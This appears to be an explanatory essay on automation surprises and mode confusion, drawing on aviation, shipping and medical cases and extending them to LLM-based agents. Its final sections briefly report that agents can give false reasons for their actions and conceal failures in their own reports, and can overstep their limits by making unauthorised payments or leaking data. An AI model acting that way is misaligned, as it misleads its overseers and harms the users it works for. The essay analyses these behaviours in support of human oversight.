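Whether an indicator is adequate depends on the user's task. The original pump's indicator is good enough for someone who only needs to know whether the pump is on, but not for someone who has to switch it off, because pressing the button can have different effects when the indicator shows ON.

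Moses and Shamo (*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, 2013) point out that nobody can know everything a large system might do. They propose that an operator's knowledge should at least be sound, meaning that the operator's beliefs are true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is violating its specifications. Adequacy is still hard to achieve. For example, if a car's warning light for low brake fluid is unreliable, a driver who sees it unlit can't tell whether there is enough fluid or the light has failed.

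### "Oops, it didn't arm"

A surprise on the McDonnell Douglas MD-88 became a standard example for these methods. Everett Palmer described it in 1995. It was one of five altitude deviations in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a crew that had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000. The captain selected the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. At about 4,000 feet, the captain changed to a mode that holds airspeed during the climb. Three seconds later, the capture function triggered and the autopilot began levelling off. The autopilot was now in a separate capture mode, and the capture function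 was no longer armed.

A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot left the capture mode and went back to climbing, but it would no longer level off by itself. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

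The captain's explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, and the autopilot had later disarmed it. The lasting sign of this was a blank space on the display where ALT had been. No one can read a new annunciation and stop a hand already moving in a tenth of a second, so a clearer display could not have prevented the input. It might have helped afterwards, because the aircraft still had roughly 900 feet to climb, which takes about 14 seconds at 4,000 feet per minute.

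Rushby described the autopilot using only its active vertical mode and whether capture was armed. He gave the hypothetical pilot an even simpler model, in which capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot disarms it. He then had a program called Murφ search for disagreements between the two. In 0.24 seconds, it found the sequence that led to the captain's surprise: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the selected altitude and the pilot selects vertical speed.

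That was not a real prediction, because Rushby already knew about the surprise and built the model to look for it. What happened when Rushby tried to repair the design is better evidence that the method is useful. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had examined the same problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby made that change and ran the search again, then continued until it found no more disagreements:

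| Design | Disagreement found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting a climb mode while levelling off removes the altitude limit |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude | Pressing altitude hold during the climb disarms capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| Altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Pressing the capture button again while levelling off disarms capture, but the aircraft still levels off |
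| The capture button does nothing while the aircraft levels off | None |

Leveson and Palmer had not reported the altitude hold problem, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals for the autopilot. A designer making such a repair could easily introduce a new surprise without noticing.

The last row offers only limited reassurance because Rushby made both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model ignore the button while the aircraft levelled off. The search therefore could not detect that a pilot would be surprised if they pressed the button and expected something to happen, as 737 pilots did when they pressed altitude hold on the glide slope.

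Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture is armed can change at any moment. This caused many disagreements when the display gave no help. Rushby then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the pilot could correctly predict the result of each action. The light therefore contains enough information, but the model assumes that pilots look at it, and the 747-400 pilots often failed to look at the annunciation.

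Rushby did not know how accurately the model represented a real MD-88 autopilot and offered it only as a demonstration.

### Design features that invite mode confusion

Analysts can also look for features that have caused trouble before. Leveson and colleagues identified six kinds in 1997, which Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list. The table pairs each with an illustrative case:

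| Design feature | Illustrative case |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | Similar digits can mean a rate of descent or an angle |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Pulling back on the 737 MAX's control column stops some automatic trimming but not MCAS |
| Indirect mode change | The 737-300 leaves vertical-speed mode when its speed gets too low |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The MD-88 showed that capture was no longer armed only by a blank space |
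| Limits on the operator's authority | The autopilot at Nagoya did not disengage when the pilots pushed against it |
| Unintended side effect | Selecting a lower altitude at Bangalore also changed the mode |

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for these features in a flight management system that they based on the MD-11's, with many invented details. In one case, the aircraft is descending along a programmed path and is still flying faster than the speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where the limit begins. The system levels the aircraft until it has slowed to three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears on the keypad unit, but the mode annunciation does not change, so the pilot has no direct indication that the system has changed modes.

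They also found inconsistent behaviour. If the aircraft is more than five knots too fast on the path, an "add drag" message appears and the pilot must extend the speed brakes. If it is more than five knots too slow, a "reduce drag" message appears, but the pilot does not have to do anything. The system adds thrust by itself if the speed falls to ten knots below the target. A pilot who has learned to act on the "add drag" message could reasonably think the other also requires action.

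Comparing the system with its documents also showed that the pilot's guide and the specification gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. A user who had learned the guide perfectly could therefore still have the wrong mental model.

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, turned some of Leveson's features into automatic searches. For example, pilots may be confused when a system enters a mode that they never select directly, so the team wanted a complete list of the ways into one such mode, called Roll. They began with the 19 ways they already knew. The computer then searched for one that was not on the list, and they added each one it found until there were no more, which brought the total to 21.

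Neither addition was surprising in hindsight, but people familiar with the specification had missed both. The searches also led to corrections to some of the original 19. For instance, one button was supposed to lead to Roll when the mode annunciations were off, but it would not if a pilot pressed the heading button at the same moment.

These searches may also flag many harmless features, such as the routine mode changes when an autopilot levels off at a selected altitude. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 52 transitions in a driver-assistance specification that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface. The count does not show how many of these would confuse a driver. Leveson's group concluded from the MD-88 case that analysts could not identify such errors from a software specification alone and also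 needed a simple model of the user's view.

### Machine, interface and user models of the 737 MAX

In their NASA analysis of the 737 MAX, Barshi and colleagues compare three descriptions of the same system. The machine model describes how the system works. The interface model contains the information designers expect the user to need, including displays, manuals and training. The user model is what a particular person has understood from that information. This understanding can fade with time or suffer under fatigue and stress.

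The models conflict over the control-column switch, which MCAS disables in the machine model without any indication in the interface. Barshi and colleagues call the result "apparent non-determinism", meaning that the designer can predict what pulling back will do but the pilot cannot. The imaginary pump has the same fault, because its indicator reads ON whether pressing the button will stop the pump or start it.

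Describing the interface separately from the user helps a designer choose a remedy. If the interface contains the needed information but users do not understand it, training may help. If the interface lacks that information, as it did for MCAS, even a pilot who has learned the whole manual cannot predict the system. Barshi and colleagues suggest a noticeable mode annunciation, an alert or better education.

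This analysis came after the accidents and used a simplified model of a small part of the trim system already known to be important. An engineer working before the accidents would have had to pick out that part from the whole aircraft. But the conflict was already in the design, so the engineer could have found it without foreseeing that a sensor would fail. The comparison would not have shown how hard it would be to recover from repeated MCAS activations.

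### "What's Next" diagrams

The MD-88 and 737 MAX models each cover a small part of one aircraft, but the danger at Schiphol came from an autopilot and an autothrottle using different height readings. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which would help people track what a group of automated systems will do next, given whatever else is happening. The diagrams calculate the systems' next actions and display the results. A diagram can centre on one system or cover a wider region, and the period it covers can vary.

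Woods considers this kind of looking ahead necessary for people to keep pace when events speed up. The diagrams have the same aim as Mumaw's interpreter display but cover several interacting systems.

Woods gives an example involving an automation surprise and links to an online demonstration, but reports no test of whether the diagrams help people anticipate what the systems will do. Woods says that people have made custom examples but that there are no tools yet for producing them in large systems. An evaluation could give some users the diagrams and others ordinary displays, then compare how many upcoming changes each group predicts and how quickly. It should include busy periods, when a diagram of many systems might be too much to read.

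### Whose mental model should the computer use?

An analyst can't observe a user's mental model directly, so Rushby uses a plausible one, based on training materials or suggested by experts. This is reasonable for finding bad designs, since a design that conflicts with what pilots learn in training deserves attention even if some pilots have a more accurate model.

Researchers can also measure a user's mental model. Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, describes a study of the autonomous wheelchair Rolland. The researchers interviewed a user to obtain the mental model and worked out the machine's behaviour from its program code. They then wrote both as formal specifications, 1,200 lines in all, and had a computer compare them. An interview may still miss beliefs that people act on but do not think to mention. The 737-300 pilots would have been hard to model from their answers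 alone, because they knew about the autothrottle but did not apply that knowledge.

Users also have different mental models, so a design that suits one user may surprise another. Rushby suggests checking an A320 pilot's mental model against the A340 to find what a pilot changing aircraft needs to learn. An analyst could also take the model in the training manual and simplify it in the ways Javaux described. Each additional model covers more users, but the search can't cover beliefs that no one thought to include.

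The description of the machine may be wrong too, because manuals can contain errors, as Javaux found in the 737's manual. If an analyst copies a mistake from the manual into both models, comparing them will not reveal it.

### Too many states to search

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. A machine with 20 independent on/off settings has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Rushby's models had 7 to 14. Rushby reports that programs routinely search tens of millions of states one by one, and often far more with methods that handle many states at once, but a whole cockpit can still have too many to search.

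Analysts therefore simplify their models. Rushby's model recorded only whether the aircraft was near or at the selected altitude, not its exact height. It also allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. These sequences can cause false alarms, but they do not hide the kind of disagreement Rushby was looking for, because the model still includes every possible sequence.

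However, leaving out a variable that affects the mode can hide a surprise. Joshi and colleagues also used a theorem prover, a program that helps people prove statements about a system by logical steps. It does not have to check every state, but it usually took them more effort than model checking and required more expertise.

Rushby's models also omit time. They show that a pilot could select vertical speed just after the autopilot starts to level off, but not how likely this is or how long the pilot would have to recover. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to look for automation surprises early in design. A simulation can follow an aircraft's speed and height through time, and model checking can look for sequences that a simulation might never try.

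Comparing mental models also leaves out much of what people do. Rushby acknowledges that it does not cover pilots who have too much to attend to or cannot recall the right model. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) uses separate models for the person's goals and tasks, the interface, the automation and the environment. Separate models can represent more of the situation, but they also give the computer more combinations to search.

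### When a mismatch does no harm

Even a real mismatch between the user's belief and the machine's state may not matter. If a user thinks the pump is still filling when it has stopped, no harm follows as long as the user leaves the button alone. In Rushby's model of the forgetful pilot, some false beliefs remained, but the pilot used the light to correct them before acting. Rushby therefore checked for mismatches only after the pilot's actions. That check suits actions with unexpected effects, but it would miss a pilot who should have acted and did nothing.

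*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) proposes measuring the disagreement as a distance. If a person and a machine observe different values of the same quantity, the distance is the difference between those values. Wen assumes that the severity of the conflict grows exponentially with this distance, but gives no accident data to support that. The 737 with the outdated cruise altitude is a counterexample, since the crew and the computer could agree exactly on the aircraft's height and still disagree about when it would descend. Wen also defines a distance between interpretations, but concedes that human interpretation is very hard to measure.

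A designer could instead start with the harm and work backwards. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapt such a method in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. The method looks for ways that people and automated controllers could together cause a loss, and it can include organisations and safety culture as well as software. For the pump, the analyst would begin with an overflowing tank and ask which beliefs could lead someone to start the pump or leave it running. The analyst would then find the mistaken press in Holding and ignore a false belief that never affects the water level. But the method relies on analysts to think of the dangerous situations, whereas a model checker tries every sequence its model allows.

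## Do the same conditions cause surprises outside the cockpit?

Airline pilots are unusual users because they train on one type of aircraft, pass examinations on it and work in pairs under detailed procedures. If the three conditions explain automation surprises in general, they should also turn up where the users and machines are quite different. Woods and Sarter wrote in 1998 that the same patterns lay behind studies of physicians using computers in critical care, but one of the clearest cases comes from a ship.

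### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening, in clear weather, it ran onto a shoal ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to a loose cable. The autopilot followed a stored route, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched by itself to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed. These estimates left out wind and current, but the autopilot treated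 them as satellite positions and so did not correct for the drift. The wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour for some 33 hours.

The officers had several chances to notice:

| Time | What happened | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:52 pm | The receiver chirped for a second and displayed its new mode | Nobody noticed |
| 10 June, 6:45 pm | A buoy appeared on the radar where the officers expected the one marking the shipping lane | The chief officer took it for that buoy, but it was probably another, about 15 miles away |
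| About 8:30 pm | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| By 9:45 pm | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| Soon after 10:10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |
| 10:20 pm | The ship veered sharply | The second officer switched to manual steering |

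The captain ran to the bridge, saw Nantucket on the radar and ordered a hard turn. The ship struck before the helmsman could respond.

### The three conditions on the ship's bridge

The receiver's change to dead reckoning was an indirect mode change. The cruise line had configured the receiver to do this if it lost the satellite signal, but nobody on the bridge had commanded it.

The feedback was weak. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch alarm, then displayed SOL and DR in very small characters on a screen three inches high. These meant that it had no satellite solution and was dead reckoning. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. At the console, the map still showed the ship on its planned track and looked just as it would have with a working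 receiver.

Yet the officers read the ship's coordinates from the receiver every hour to plot on a paper chart, so the letters DR were probably in front of one of them about thirty times. They all knew what the letters meant. Like the 747-400 pilots who looked at a false mode annunciation without calling it out, they apparently noticed only the information they were looking for. The captain required the plotting as a check on the automation, but the plotted positions came from the same receiver as the map's, so the two would agree even when the receiver was wrong.

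The gap in the officers' mental model concerned an alarm. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if

distance between the receiver's position and the autopilot's estimate > 200 metres.

When the receiver is working, the alarm compares a real position with an estimate. When the receiver is also dead reckoning, it uses the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two estimates agree almost exactly, however far the ship has drifted. The alarm could detect satellite positions that jumped about, but not this failure. The NTSB thinks the officers probably did not know about this limitation.

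Their experience had taught them otherwise. On earlier voyages, the satellite position had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, which the crew called chopping. The receiver chirped and showed SOL and DR then too, but the map also jumped and the alarm usually sounded. An officer could reasonably conclude that bad satellite data always sets off the alarm. Javaux described this kind of simplification in 737 pilots.

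Chopping happened on the same ship as the grounding, with the same receiver, which changed mode without a command, and the officers presumably had the same gap in their understanding of the alarm. The main difference was that the feedback during chopping was hard to miss, and the officers responded by switching the autopilot to a mode that held a steady course. The comparison is uncontrolled, since a few minutes of drift would have done little harm even if nobody had noticed, but it is better evidence that weak feedback mattered than the grounding alone.

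The poor feedback began between the receiver and the autopilot. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning but to keep identifying itself as a GPS receiver. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check for the invalid mark. The autopilot's designers expected a receiver with no satellite signal to send blank data or a position that never changed. Either design might have worked with different equipment. Rayo and colleagues found similar failures in their aviation cases.

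An old setting disabled another safeguard. The shallow-water alarm was set to zero metres, which stopped it from sounding constantly in harbour. The officers said they normally set it to three metres at sea, but nobody had changed it. At three metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Like the outdated cruise altitude in the 737's computer, the setting had no visible effect until the alarm was needed.

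### Were the officers complacent?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first. It also blamed poor training, deficiencies in the design of the navigation system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The satellite system had been reliable for more than three years, and the investigators thought this might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position data.

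The officers also had Loran-C, which works out a position from radio stations on land. It was running throughout and showed the correct position at the grounding, but the second officer did not use it to check the satellite receiver. The chief officer testified that at 5 and 6 pm the two systems gave positions about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the drift, which would have reached about 14 miles by 5 pm if it was steady.

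The second officer said he reported a buoy he had not seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Even if he did not understand the alarm, the missing buoy and unexpected red lights were reason enough to look at a wider area on the radar, which would have shown him Nantucket. The case for complacency is therefore stronger here than in the Dutch pilot survey, which relied on pilots' own ratings of trust.

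The two explanations fit different parts of the voyage. For most of the first day, the ship was in open ocean with no landmarks, and only the receiver's small screen or a comparison with Loran-C could have revealed the problem. Weak feedback and the misunderstood alarm largely explain why nobody looked for one. On the last evening, the evidence was visible through the window, and excessive trust in the map better explains the second officer's inaction. STN Atlas had warned in its instructions that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

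Training had not prepared the officers well for either problem. The second officer had joined the ship in May and had three weeks of on-the-job training, which also covered fire drills and maintenance. No examination tested his knowledge of the navigation system. He had learned it in routine conditions, so he probably had little practice recognising a malfunction.

### Infusion devices in the operating room

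Moll van Charante, Cook, Woods and colleagues studied how physicians in operating rooms used automated infusion devices, which control how fast a drug flows into a patient's vein. Woods and Sarter cite this 1993 work as showing the same patterns found in the cockpit, but it is not independent confirmation because Woods took part in both lines of research.

*To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) describes a case from heart surgery. Before the operation, a nurse who was new to the hospital set up three infusion devices, one of them a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthetist was late from another operation and only glanced at them. Halfway through the surgery, the patient's blood pressure rose, and the anaesthetist started one of the devices to bring it down. He saw no drips, found a closed clamp on the tube and opened it. Another device then sounded a blockage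 alarm. He dealt with the blockage, went back to the first device and found that its drug had been flowing freely into the patient. The team treated the overdose and the patient recovered.

Two of the three conditions are fairly easy to find. Feedback was weak, in that the alarm drew the anaesthetist's attention to a blockage he could easily clear, while the overdose went unnoticed. He and the nurse also had a gap in their mental models, since neither knew whether an infusion device could have a built-in mechanism to prevent free flow.

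It is doubtful whether the machine acted on its own, which is the remaining condition. The anaesthetist had opened the clamp moments earlier, and he was convinced that someone had inserted the tube wrongly. If so, the drug flowed because the device was not controlling it. The case is compatible with Woods and Sarter's claim, which allows for surprises without all three conditions, but it cannot support the idea that surprises are most likely when all three are present.

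The hospital never established the cause. When its staff reviewed the case two weeks later, someone had thrown the tubing away, and the pump worked normally when engineers tested it. The NTSB had much better evidence from the ship, where a log on the bridge had printed the course and speed from the receiver, and used it to time the failure to within minutes. As Kohn and colleagues point out, medical accidents usually harm one patient at a time and attract less attention than a crash. Hospitals may therefore have many more automation surprises than anyone has investigated.

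Cook and Woods also followed physicians as they began to use a new monitoring system in cardiac anaesthesia. According to PSNet's *Adapting to new technologies in the operating room* (2015), they traced how the physicians interacted with the computer and found that the system created new cognitive burdens. This finding is more relevant to clumsy automation than to surprises, because a machine can add mental work even when it does exactly what its user expects.

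Cars would be another natural test, since driver-assistance systems also have modes, but Byrnes and Sturton's computer search for confusing transitions involved no drivers.

### Software agents as partners that act alone

In 1998, Woods and Sarter quoted a joking definition of a software agent as a program so obscure that its user must think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". "Agent" now usually means a program built on a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes an agent, which "pursues a goal", from an ordinary process, which "executes a program".

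Acting without an immediately preceding instruction is the whole purpose of such a program. The first condition is therefore present almost whenever someone uses one, and it cannot by itself explain why some agents surprise their users more than others. How much an agent does between one look and the next is more informative. If each step has a chance *p* of departing from what the user expects, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *k* steps is

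1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* at 1 per cent, this gives:

| Steps between looks | Chance of at least one unexpected step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |

In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, because each one builds on the last. An early departure can therefore affect every later step, much as one wrong position on the Royal Majesty carried over into the next.

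### Woods's warning about agents

In a December 2025 presentation, Woods extends the aviation argument to agents. People are giving more authority to more capable software, which can do more damage when it misbehaves. Modern systems increase the danger because they have many connected layers, and a fault in one can take down seemingly unrelated services. Woods's main example is the Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025. Other large outages followed within about a month, including at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare.

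These outages are good evidence that failures spread through connected software, but they don't show how agents behave, and Woods does not attribute them to agents. The eighteen cases that Rayo and colleagues analysed are all from aviation. The argument about agents is therefore a forecast by analogy. It is plausible because an agent that relies on another program's output can act on that program's mistakes, as the ship's autopilot did.

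Woods does report that when people worked with AI, its help had both good and bad effects, depending on how hard the problem was, and its explanations did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. The second finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make agents observable by having them explain themselves. But the presentation gives no numbers, so readers cannot judge how large the effects were or how far they apply to agents that work alone for long periods.

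As a remedy, Woods wants developers to test people and agents together and see how well they coordinate when something disrupts the work. An agent that scores well alone on routine tasks might still leave its user confused after an interruption.

### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes the abilities that human oversight requires. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act rely on this oversight to make risky systems safer. A user who hands over the work gets less practice at it and knows less about its current state. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for approval faster than anyone can review them, so the user starts approving without reading. When something goes wrong, the user is poorly prepared to notice it or take over. In 1983, the psychologist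 Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation as an irony of automation.

Much of this matches the other two conditions. An agent's full record of its work provides a lot of data, but the agent's observability may still be low.

The most specific evidence about mental models comes from a study of software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible, since a developer who checked every line might gain little from using an agent. But Foster points out that an agent can revise its course of action while it works, so a plan that was accurate at the start may not describe what the agent does later. Like the 737 crews who called out a mode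 without looking at the display, the developers relied on their expectations, which are usually right.

This study describes how developers supervise agents, but it does not establish how often agents depart from their plans or how often that surprises anyone. The broader claim that overseeing agents weakens the overseer has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues argue for it in a position paper, drawing much of their case from older automation and other uses of AI, such as help with writing essays. Someone who loses practice at writing may also lose the ability to supervise an agent, but establishing this would require a study that follows the same overseers over time.

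They propose that developers build in pauses at important moments and design displays that help users catch up on what an agent has done. Employers could rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. The pauses would have to be rare, because frequent requests for approval are part of the problem. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment also often missed conflicts in actions they were asked to approve.

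### Where the comparison breaks down

An autopilot chooses among behaviours that its designers specified in advance. In Foster's terms, it executes a policy, whereas an agent generates one by working out a course of action that did not exist before it received the goal. Javaux found the rules for the 737's modes hard to collect, but they existed. Nobody can write an equivalent list for an agent's choices. Rushby's method for the MD-88, which used a computer to compare the complete set of rules with a user's mental model, therefore cannot be applied to an agent.

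The software around the agent is more predictable. Foster notes that an agent is limited by its permissions, its interfaces and the actions available to it. A user may not know how an agent will organise a set of files, but may be certain that it cannot send them to anyone because it has no internet connection. Designers could apply the methods for finding mode confusion to these limits, for example by checking whether a "read only" setting prevents every kind of change.

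An agent may also respond differently to the same request each time, because language models usually choose their output partly at random. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes old drafts on 5 per cent of runs. The chance that a user sees no deletion in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A 737 pilot surprised by the altitude hold button can learn the condition that explains the surprise, but a user of this agent might compare the runs and find no such condition. A good mental model of an agent would therefore have to include a range of possible actions and roughly how likely each one is.

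Even an accurate mental model can go out of date. An airliner's mode logic may stay the same for years, and pilots get training when they move to another type. But a company can replace the language model inside an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or appearance. Pilots with long experience tended to have fewer surprises, but long experience with an agent may then make a user confident that it will behave in ways it no longer does.

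An agent's feedback differs from a cockpit's in both quantity and kind. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 words of log a minute and a person reads 240. Each minute of the agent's work then takes more than four minutes to read, and a person supervising ten agents would fall behind by more than 40 minutes of reading every minute. An airliner's crew has far less to read, because its mode annunciations are only a few abbreviations.

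A summary is an unreliable solution when the agent writes it, as it often does. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, and their reports can conceal failures. False feedback may be worse than weak feedback, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking. The Royal Majesty had both, since the receiver showed the correct mode in tiny letters while the large map on the console showed the wrong position. Reading only an agent's summary is like relying on that map. Checking which files have changed, or which payments have left an account, is closer to consulting Loran-C, because that evidence does not depend on the agent's report.

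A crew who disconnect the autopilot must immediately fly the aircraft, but a person who stops a software agent can often leave the task unfinished while working out what happened. This pause helps only if the damage is reversible. Mitchell and colleagues say an agent might make unauthorised payments or release private data, and stopping the agent would not undo either.

Software agents could also make the three conditions easier to test. The experiment with a simulated climb would have needed about 2,600 pilots. Far more people can use a software agent. Researchers could record a single run in which an agent does something unexpected and replay it to thousands of people. Some participants would approve each step, while others would watch the agent proceed alone. Some would learn beforehand how the agent handles such tasks, and some would see a clear list of changes instead of the raw log.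 Because everyone would see the same run, differences in the agent's behavior could not affect the comparison. But participants would have none of their own files or money at stake, so they might pay less attention than they would at work.
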